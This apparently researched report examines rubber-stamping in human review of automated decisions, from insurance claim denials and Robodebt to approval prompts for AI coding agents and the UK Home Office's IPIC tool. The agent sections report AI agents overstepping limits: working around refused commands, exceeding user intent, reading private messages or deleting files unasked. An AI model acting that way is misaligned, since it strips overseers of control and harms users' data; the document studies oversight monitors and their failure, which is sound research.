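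According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 denials took about 10 seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

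These figures show how little time the doctors spent, but they are weaker evidence about throughput targets. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, though ProPublica does not report a required number or a penalty for being slow. The speed seems to have come from the design of PxDx. Alan Muney, the former executive who led its development, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims, and that checking each one would mean hiring many more medical directors.

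Muney also explained that Cigna used to pay small claims because a proper denial can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars to process. Cheap signatures made it worthwhile to deny them. In 2014, Cigna was paying for a nerve test without looking at the patient's file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. It then began denying claims for the test, still without reviewing them.

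Cigna disputes much of this in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. It describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that involves no algorithm or AI and is used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says the patient has already had the treatment when the claim is reviewed, and the physician can resubmit the claim with a corrected code. It also says that the process automatically approves and pays 94% of claims, that medical directors do review the mismatches, and that they have no incentive to deny claims.

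The 94% figure does not help Cigna much, because those claims never reach a doctor. Cigna's reply also omits the 1.2 seconds. Its better argument is that matching codes is so simple that a doctor who spent an hour on them would reach the same result. But the patient's file sometimes changes the answer. Cigna refused to pay $350 for one man's vitamin D test, and a company doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

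No court has settled who is right. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) let part of a proposed class action go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. Courthouse News reports that the judge relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is necessary. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to decide whether certain services are medically necessary. The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

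### Was there anyone to hurry at Robodebt?

The EDPS attributes the failure of oversight in Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme, largely to volume targets. It says that employees were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but that many processed them without a proper review. Some testimony supports this. A compliance officer told the Royal Commission into the scheme that an office spreadsheet ranked staff by the calls they made and the debts they raised.

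But a throughput target can only rush a decision that a person reviews. Before Robodebt, staff manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies between the income people reported and their tax records. Services Australia, which runs the welfare system, lists several versions of the scheme, starting with a manual process in 2015 and then an online one. BTW Media dates the online version to 2016 and notes that later versions involved more staff.

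The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found the automation extremely rigid, describing business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). It advised putting human agency at the centre of the design of future systems. So the EDPS account probably fits the staffed versions of the scheme. It fits the online version badly, because the main problem there was that the rules had taken over work that a compliance officer used to do.

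More time would not necessarily have fixed the staffed versions either, because the error was in the rule for calculating debts. When the agency could not explain a discrepancy, it spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses their job and claims benefits. Averaging assigns them $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, so they appear to owe money.

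A reviewer who could only confirm that 26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000 would approve this debt however much time they had. To stop it, they would need the payslips and the power to reject the average. At least one employee, the compliance officer Colleen Taylor, saw the problem and wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 about debts based on averaged income, as The Mandarin recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The scheme continued until late 2019.

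### The case for targets

Delay also does harm, which a count of wrong decisions leaves out. If the payments reviewer checked every payment carefully, they would clear 80 a day and 320 would join the queue. After 20 working days, 6,400 suppliers' bills would be waiting, which is another 80 days of work. A disability claimant may have no income while waiting for a decision. Frakes and Wasserman cite an estimate that an extra year of waiting for patent decisions could cost the world economy close to $12 billion.

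Removing the target would not relieve the time pressure either. If 400 payments arrive every day and the company employs one reviewer, that reviewer has about a minute for each, with or without a target. Overwork was also part of the problem in the Polish job centres. Posner similarly argues that if Social Security had hired more judges, each would have had more time and might have denied more claims, yet nobody would call the hiring an interference with their independence.

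Targets can also make waiting times more even, because without them a claimant whose file goes to a slow judge waits longer. But a target that counts decisions can only even out speed, not outcomes. Frakes and Wasserman cite earlier studies in which the outcome of a patent application depended largely on which examiner handled it, even though those examiners already had quotas.

An organisation that measures only speed will tend to set the target too high, because a backlog is much easier to see than a bad decision. Frakes and Wasserman raise this possibility for the Patent Office, and cite a 2015 report by a federal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, that found its policies for reviewing the quality of examiners' decisions largely ineffective. They roughly estimate that giving every examiner as much time per application as a junior (GS-7) examiner gets would save more in patent lawsuits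 than it would cost in salaries.

The payments company can do the same calculation. If each wrong payment costs it 100, as in the cost model, and careful checks fall at random, each reviewer from the second to the fifth would catch about 1.7 more wrong payments a day and save 166. If reviewers can check suspicious payments first, the first reviewer already catches 6 of the 8 wrong payments, and a second would catch only about half a payment more a day, saving 47. The company cannot know which estimate is closer to the truth unless someone also checks some of the payments that look fine.

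## Approving the actions of AI agents

A programmer who uses an AI coding agent on a private project has no manager or throughput target. They can take as long as they like over each approval, and they bear the damage if they approve something harmful. Evidence from 2026 suggests that people can miss a great deal even when nobody is hurrying them, so pressure from employers may not fully explain rubber-stamping.

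### How approval prompts work

A coding agent proposes a command, the software runs it, and the agent uses the result to choose the next command. An approval prompt pauses this loop before the command runs. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code's manual mode, the software stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the software to stop asking about commands of that kind. Manual mode was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to replace it.

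The prompt usually shows the command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits everything in that script, which the user may never have opened. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge by. (A few reports involved both.)

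A refusal may also have less effect than it seems to, because it stops one command and the agent then looks for another way to finish the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking but kept working. The programmer could not tell whether it had respected the refusals or found a way around them.

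### Anthropic's data

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a figure of 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention.

As with the Spanish police officers who nearly always followed VioGén, such a high approval rate does not prove inattention, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, so they are evidently willing to refuse when they have something readable to judge. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted.

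Many users had stopped reading approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews commands automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

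Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have been a poor second check behind the classifier. They caught only 5% of the dangerous commands it missed, so adding them would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

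The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Part of this decline may come from which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly probably get there sooner. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

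### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic was justifying a product change. It had already built the classifier, and the experiment compared that classifier with the prompts it was meant to replace. The company also chose the commands and the testers, though none of this makes the counts wrong.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. They may also have wanted to finish and get paid. But knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful than usual. Someone protecting three years of their own work might do much better than 13.6%, and the experiment can't show how much better.

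It also left out the kind of judgment where users have an advantage. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse from the agent has no effect on it. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders the flagged commands. On real work by Anthropic employees, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions that were blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in a small set of 52 cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share of dangerous actions that were missed from 6.6% to 17%.

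According to Anthropic, in the cases it missed, the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer what users already know they meant. The testers had no project of their own, so they had no such intentions.

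Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users choose which mode to work in. Anthropic had advised them in March that the classifier was no substitute for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure, so anyone who followed this advice would have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. It still recommends that people review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

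An independent experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had a very different result. It studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

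Participants in Yan's study spent about 8 seconds on each request, so they were hardly studying them. But bad actions made up more than a third of the total, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a long run of harmless ones. The studies differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most, but 13.6% is clearly not a fixed limit on human attention. Short sessions and readable prompts are not enough either, since 12 of Yan's 34 participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

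### A model of the tiring reviewer

If attention runs out, a system that refers more actions to a person could end up less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. It uses 125 actions by coding agents, mostly chosen to be hard to judge, of which Turan labelled 83 as needing a person's approval or an outright block. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score run automatically and the rest go to the reviewer, whose reliability is

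r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of actions referred so far, and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until n exceeds C. After that, each referral lowers the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. If C is 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th referral and 20% from the 65th onwards.

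A dangerous action can get through in two ways. The software may let it run without human approval, or may refer it to a reviewer who is too tired to notice the danger. Referring more actions reduces the first risk but increases the second.

| Referrals before tiring (C) | Safest share to refer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
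| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, referring about two thirds of the actions is safer than referring all of them. Suppose a reviewer has passed C but has not yet reached the 20% floor, and ten dangerous actions are still to come. One more referral lowers the chance of catching each of the ten by 2 percentage points, so the reviewer catches 0.2 fewer of them on average. The extra referral is therefore worthwhile only if it has more than a 20% chance of being a catch itself, and the chance for a routine file edit is far lower.

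Turan assumed the fatigue and did not measure it. The conclusion that referring every action to a reviewer does harm follows from the formula, as Turan admits, and so does the figure of two thirds. The formula also overestimates reviewers. A fresh reviewer in the model catches everything, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions, less than the most exhausted reviewer in Turan's model. The risk labels are debatable too, because they came from a language model playing three different reviewers, whose labels agreed only moderately.

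Yan's experiment offers a weak test of the idea. For a second group of participants, an automatic reviewer handled 8 of the 18 actions. This group got the other 10 prompts, including all 7 bad actions, but blocked 53.9% of those, no more than the people who answered all 18 prompts. However, Turan's model would predict little difference, because 18 prompts are within or only just beyond the assumed capacity of one person. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the matter, which would give some people hundreds of prompts and others a well-chosen fraction of them.

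There is a good case for selective referral even without the formula. Because time was short, the payments reviewer caught far more by checking suspicious payments first. Companies are moving in this direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants to refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. It also describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

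### A company that doubled its output

A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and a colleague normally approves it before it becomes part of the product. When an AI agent writes the code, the reviewer judges the finished code rather than a single command, and usually isn't the person who gave the agent its task.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44 a month, up from 21.

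The number of pull requests at the company had more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. The share that automatic reviewers covered rose from 19% to 84%.

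The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. These results do not show more bad code getting through, and they count against the view that thinner human review must quickly lead to disaster.

Reversions are good at revealing changes that visibly break something and that the team soon undoes. A sudden increase in such changes would probably have shown up. But somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can reverse the change, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Teams also repair many faults with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and they never reverse code that is merely hard to maintain. He and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such problems.

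A steady reversion rate doesn't show that the human reviewers had been useless, because automatic reviewers took over part of the work and the AI models that wrote the code improved during the same months. An approval without a comment may come from someone who read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. After the target came in, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first review to completion.

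*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors accounted for it, rather than AI-written code in general.

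### What an employer adds

Anthropic's testers approved 86% of what they should have stopped and Yan's participants approved 40%, although neither group had a boss to question their refusals. Under the cost model, a programmer working alone on a private project has little reason to approve an action they believe is wrong. They would suffer both the damage from a bad command and the delay from a needless stop, so their refusal threshold should be about right. But they never come to doubt the command, because it is hard to read and the previous fifty were harmless, so removing a target would not help them.

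In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help much either. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, and 43% among those who had not. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, a useful check because heavy users probably hear of more problems and also approve more.

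An employer can make things worse in at least two ways, the first of which is to increase the volume of work to review. At the company that doubled its output, little changed on the date of the announcement, and output grew as each developer started using AI and then used it more. Reviewers seem to have felt the pressure mainly as a longer queue. The company also measured its success by the number of completed pull requests, so refusing one did not count toward that success.

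The second is deadlines, which make every pause worse for the person who causes it. One of the 18 practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed described having three hours to deliver something and deciding to read none of it. Another approved requests without much thought when rushed. In a follow-up survey, about a third of 107 respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, though habit could explain this as much as pressure. Nearly as many, 31%, said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so having an employer can also make people more careful.

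None of these studies compares the same people with and without a deadline or a target, as Frakes and Wasserman did with patent examiners. Inattention with no manager present is well documented, at least in artificial settings. The evidence on how much employers add to this inattention when a reviewer is approving an agent's actions is still largely anecdotes and one company's records.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that both the design of agents and the organisation of work need to change. Their central claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", goes further than Turan's model. A tired reviewer can presumably recover with rest, but they think that people who mostly approve an agent's work gradually lose the skill to judge it. They also fear that if developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals will reward confident, easily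 skimmed summaries, which will make later reviewers even more careless. This is a position paper, and its evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI and automation. One example is a study of people who wrote essays with a language model.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions. They partly accept that better tools would help, and want developers to group related actions so that a person can judge them together, and to automate checks that need no judgment. Anthropic's classifier does something like this automated checking, but it returns decisions to the user only when it cannot resolve them itself, or after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.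 Their argument implies that a user who is so rarely asked to decide will be out of practice when a decision matters.

They also recommend that deployers give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks, plant errors to test their attention, end output targets that discourage scrutiny, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from the approval. A programmer working alone can take breaks but has nobody else to review the agent's actions. An employer could assign the reviewing to someone who isn't waiting for the agent to finish.

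## When refusing takes more work than approving

A programmer can usually refuse a coding agent's command with a keystroke. In an office, a refusal may require a written explanation, extra evidence or a superior's signature, while an approval takes one click. This extra work is C in the cost model, and a large enough C stops a reviewer from refusing at all.

Suppose the payments company requires a form with every refusal, and the form takes ten minutes. Six refusals a day would take an hour of work and stop six wrong payments, which is well worth the time for the company. But the reviewer has to clear an average of one payment a minute, so each form puts them ten payments behind. The company could remove this penalty by counting each refusal as ten extra payments towards the day's target.

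A demand for extra evidence can block refusals that the reviewer would otherwise make. If the company accepts a refusal only with proof that the payment is wrong, the reviewer can still stop a supplier who bills twice, because the first payment is on file. Refusing to pay for goods that never arrived is harder, because the reviewer has to prove that something did not happen. A reviewer who is 70% sure that the payment is wrong must then approve it, whatever B, F and C are. Similarly, US patent examiners need legal grounds to refuse an application.

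### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The UK Home Office, the immigration ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which enforcement action its staff should consider next. The tool applies rules that the Home Office wrote and involves no machine learning. It searches the widest possible pool of records, managers can narrow the results to fit their priorities, and staff get a ranked list. A caseworker accepts a recommendation if the action seems appropriate and rejects it if not. This description comes from the Home Office's account to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, as reported in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) on a request for documents about the tool.

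*Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that caseworkers must give an explanation when they reject an automated recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials who face backlogs and what it calls "punishing targets" from rubber-stamping recommendations when that is so much less work.

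A caseworker who has second thoughts has less time to correct an acceptance than a rejection, even though a wrong acceptance is the error that hurts the person concerned. If managers can change the entry too, they also have longer to reverse a rejection. The difference might still be harmless, because an acceptance may lead to further work within days, after which changing the entry would undo nothing.

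The harm done by a careless acceptance depends on what IPIC recommends, which Privacy International and the Home Office dispute. Privacy International says the training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers the residence rights of EU citizens after Brexit. The Home Office says that IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should work on next, and that it is not used for decisions to grant bail, set bail conditions or direct someone's removal. The ICO agreed with the Home Office's reading of the training guide. Even on that reading, IPIC's recommendations can affect how soon a person faces possible enforcement.

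In August 2025 the group complained formally to the ICO (*Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, 2025). Alongside the complaint, it published the redacted staff manuals, including separate versions for caseworkers and managers (*ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, 2025). The group argues in the complaint that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

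It also covers a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The alternative is to carry a device that requires biometric checks several times a day. The tool uses an automated "harm score" to set the minimum time on the ankle tag. Staff used it routinely in 2023, for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days.

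### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office told the ICO that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that staff are encouraged to reject those they find inappropriate, and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". It added that after accepting a recommendation, staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system for it to happen.

The absence of accept and reject targets matters because nobody is formally required to agree with the tool. Caseworkers could still have a target for the number of cases they handle, or a queue long enough to have the same effect. Encouragement to reject is also welcome, but the caseworker still has to write the same explanation.

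The strongest point in the reply is that caseworkers must enter accepted actions by hand, since work that follows an approval reduces C. If entering the action takes five minutes and explaining a rejection takes two, rejecting is quicker. But the two tasks may feel different, because entering an action is ordinary casework, while an explanation gives a manager something to disagree with. The dispute would be much easier to judge with figures on how long each task takes, how often caseworkers reject, and how often someone later changes a rejection.

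The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of the tool when deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret. It did not have to decide whether caseworkers review the recommendations properly, or whether the tool complies with data protection law.

### Where the regulator's inquiry stands

Those questions are part of the 2025 complaint, which asks the ICO to stop the Home Office from using personal data in either tool. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating. In its *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging*, written after the start of December 2025, Privacy International said it had not heard of a decision and hoped for developments in 2026.

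The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (March 2026) promised that conclusions from its work on automated decisions in central government would follow later that year, but did not mention IPIC. As of early December 2026, the regulator does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. That probably means little, since the group's earlier complaint about GPS tags took 18 months to produce an enforcement notice and this one is less than 16 months old.

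The ICO reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026 over a border watchlist system called Helios. Before Helios, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. After the system went live on 2 October 2024, officers had to ask the original record's owner to correct it, but they had no dedicated way to do so. The Home Office also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, staff sent the old team 87 requests in the first ten days, but that team could no longer correct the records. The Home Office acknowledged that others may have reported nothing because they did not know how.

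The Home Office introduced an online form in October 2025. Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* explains that officers could now identify a case by a reference number. By March 2026 they had made more than 6,500 reports, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

That is more than 40 reports a day, compared with about nine a day in the first days of Helios. The comparison is rough, because a year of uncorrected errors had built up by the time the form was introduced. Reporting a bad record also differs from rejecting a recommendation, and it probably annoys nobody. Still, staff evidently knew of thousands of problems that the earlier procedure had kept them from reporting, and the number of records removed suggests that the new reports were not mostly baseless.

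### When a refusal has to survive escalation

Now suppose that the payments reviewer needs a manager's agreement before a refusal counts. Let s be the probability that the refusal survives this escalation. The reviewer does the extra work C every time. B and F arise only if the refusal survives, because a payment that the manager releases is neither a good catch nor a needless stop. Refusing is then worthwhile when

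s × [pB − (1 − p)F] > C

Dividing by s and moving the terms with p to the left gives the new refusal threshold:

p > (F + C/s) / (B + F)

With B = 5, F = 3 and C = 1, the threshold is 50% if every refusal survives, 62.5% if half do, and 100% if only a fifth do. When only a fifth survive, the reviewer has to make five refusals for each one that stands, and the work of making them uses up the whole gain of 5. If even fewer survive, the reviewer approves even payments that are certainly wrong.

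Escalation usually adds work as well. If the reviewer also has to write the manager a memo, which raises C to 2, and the manager upholds half of the refusals, the threshold is 87.5%. Escalation can also be worse for the reviewer if the blame for holding up a good payment, F, remains after a reversal. The earlier figure of 73%, for managers who reverse half of the refusals, is based on the assumption that it does.

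These figures assume that good and bad refusals are equally likely to be upheld, but a careful manager would uphold more of the good ones. Suppose the manager upholds 90% of refusals of wrong payments and only 10% of refusals of right ones. The reviewer then keeps most of the credit for good catches and avoids most of the penalty for needless stops. The threshold becomes (0.1 × 3 + 1) / (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3), or about 27%, well below the 50% that applies without a manager. A second opinion can therefore make reviewers more willing to refuse, if the manager has the time and knowledge to tell a good refusal from a bad one.

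### What happens if nobody answers

Managers are busy, and some escalated cases get no reply before the payment is due. The company has to decide in advance whether such a payment goes out or stays on hold.

Suppose the manager reads only a quarter of the refusals in time and agrees with 80% of those. If unanswered payments go out, a refusal stands only when the manager reads it in time and agrees with it, so s is 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. The threshold is then 100%, and the reviewer stops refusing. The manager has actively overruled only 5% of the refusals and may sincerely believe that they support the reviewer. If unanswered payments stay on hold instead, s is 0.95 and the threshold is about 51%.

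The default also determines who has a reason to chase the manager. A colleague waiting for a delivery will press the manager for an answer if the payment is on hold. If the payment goes out automatically on Friday, the colleague only has to wait, and the reviewer has to do the pressing.

Approval by default can be sensible where an official's silence would otherwise hurt the weaker party. Under the EU's Services Directive of 2006, for example, a business that applies for an authorisation generally receives it if the authority misses its deadline. But when an AI system proposes to cut someone's benefit, the same rule would let the official's silence harm that person. IPIC is better designed in this respect, at least as the Home Office describes it, because no action follows until a member of staff enters it.

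If the company holds every unanswered case, a supplier with a valid invoice may wait weeks because a manager is on holiday. For an urgent payment, the company could send the case to a second manager when the first does not reply. A manager could still refuse the payment, but the supplier would not wait indefinitely.

### A second signature to refuse or to approve

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways for a pair of imperfect judges to screen projects. In a hierarchy, the first judge passes on only the projects they approve, and the second must also approve a project before it goes ahead. In a polyarchy, either judge can approve a project alone, so one that the first judge rejects gets another chance with the second. The hierarchy rejects more good projects than the polyarchy but accepts fewer bad ones.

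A rule that a manager must countersign every refusal creates what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, although it looks hierarchical on an organisation chart. It is a polyarchy because either the reviewer or the manager can approve the payment alone.

In this example, reviewers have enough time to look at all of the 400 daily payments, 8 of which are wrong. Each reviewer independently refuses 60% of the wrong payments and 5% of the right ones. As before, a wrong payment costs the company 100, and stopping a right one costs it 2.

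| Rule | Wrong payments sent | Right payments stopped | Daily cost of mistakes | Payments the second person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 3.2 | 19.6 | 359 | 0 |
| Second signature needed to refuse | 5.1 | 1.0 | 514 | 24 |
| Second signature needed to approve | 1.3 | 38.2 | 204 | 376 |

Requiring the second signature for refusals leaves the company worse off than having no second person. It prevents nearly all the needless stops, but those did little harm, and it lets through about two more wrong payments a day. Requiring it for approvals stops about two more wrong payments than the single reviewer does, but causes 19 more needless stops.

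The ranking depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. If a needless stop counted for about 10 instead of 2, all three rules would do equally well, and above that, requiring a second signature for refusals would be best. That rule could suit a hospital paying for urgent supplies, but it is unlikely to suit a system whose proposed actions are hard to undo and can safely wait, such as deleting a customer's data.

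Organisations may choose the worse rule anyway because it gives managers less work, as the last column shows. A manager who countersigns refusals sees 24 payments a day, compared with 376 for approvals. At five minutes each, countersigning approvals would take nearly five people. A company could instead require a second approval only for the 60 payments with a visible warning sign, which would take less than one person's time and cover most of the wrong payments.

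Real reviewers don't judge independently, so both two-signature rules are less extreme in practice than in the table. A manager who reads a well-argued refusal is more likely to refuse than one who sees only the invoice. A second person who knows a colleague has already approved a payment may barely look at it, as in Aghion and Tirole's case of superiors who each hope the other will investigate.

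### The case for explaining refusals

An organisation has good reasons to ask for an explanation when a caseworker departs from a rule. The rule treats everyone with the same recorded facts alike, but a caseworker who can reject recommendations without comment could spare people from one country and not those from another. Requiring a written reason makes this harder and gives a manager something to check. It also helps the caseworker if somebody questions the case later.

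Explanations also reveal faults in the tool. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which people were listed with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. Clicking "reject" protects one person from such an error, but if the caseworker also writes down what was wrong, somebody can correct the record and look for others like it.

To accept a case carefully, a reviewer must judge whether the record is accurate and whether the person's circumstances make the action inappropriate, just as they would to reject it. Defenders of the one-sided rule can add that an acceptance already has a reason, because the tool selected the case under a known rule. The tool's rule explains why the case came up, but it does not show that anyone made those judgments.

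The argument about bias has a similar gap. A caseworker might reject recommendations against people from country X and accept equally doubtful ones against people from country Y. The file would contain a plausible reason for each rejection and none for the acceptances. A manager who reads only the rejections could easily miss the unfairness, which lies in the difference between the two groups. How strictly overrides need to be controlled also depends on how good people's overrides are, which varies between tasks.

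### Reasons for a sample of approvals

Requiring reasons for every approval would fix the record but is impractical at high volume. At two minutes each, nearly 400 explanations would take the payments reviewer about 13 hours a day. Requiring them for a random 5% of approvals would mean about 20 explanations and 40 minutes a day, which is manageable, although the reviewer could do about eight careful checks in that time.

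The sample would give managers approvals to compare with refusals, but it would catch few errors directly. In the earlier example with random checks, the reviewer let 6.6 wrong payments through each day, and a 5% sample would include one of these about every three days. Most of the benefit would have to come from reviewers checking more carefully because they might have to defend any approval. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports some evidence for this effect. In a flight-simulation experiment, people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. An office reviewer might instead paste "matches the order" into every box, so the form should ask for something specific, such as the number of the delivery note.

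Asking for explanations of a sample of approvals does little to offset the extra work of refusing. If an explanation takes one unit of work for either decision, and the software later requires one for 5% of approvals, the expected difference in work falls only from 1 to 0.95, and the refusal threshold from 50% to about 49%. To make refusing easier, the company would have to shorten the form, give reviewers time for it, or let a refusal take effect at once and collect the explanation later.

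The Home Office told the person who requested the documents that it already checks IPIC's data and rules every year by random sampling. These checks could reveal a bad rule, but they would not show whether caseworkers examine what they accept.

It could learn more by choosing some recommendations at random before the caseworker decides, and requiring reasons for either answer. For another random group, it could require no reasons. If caseworkers rejected more recommendations in both groups than under the present rule, having to explain only rejections had probably discouraged them from rejecting. If they rejected more only when they had to explain either answer, it would be more natural to conclude that having to justify an acceptance makes people look harder.

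## Agreement targets, managers and careers

Explaining a refusal takes a reviewer a few minutes, but an employer can deter disagreement far more strongly by letting it affect the reviewer's appraisal, bonus or job. The most direct way to do this is with an agreement target, which sets how closely the reviewer's decisions are required or expected to match the system's outputs.

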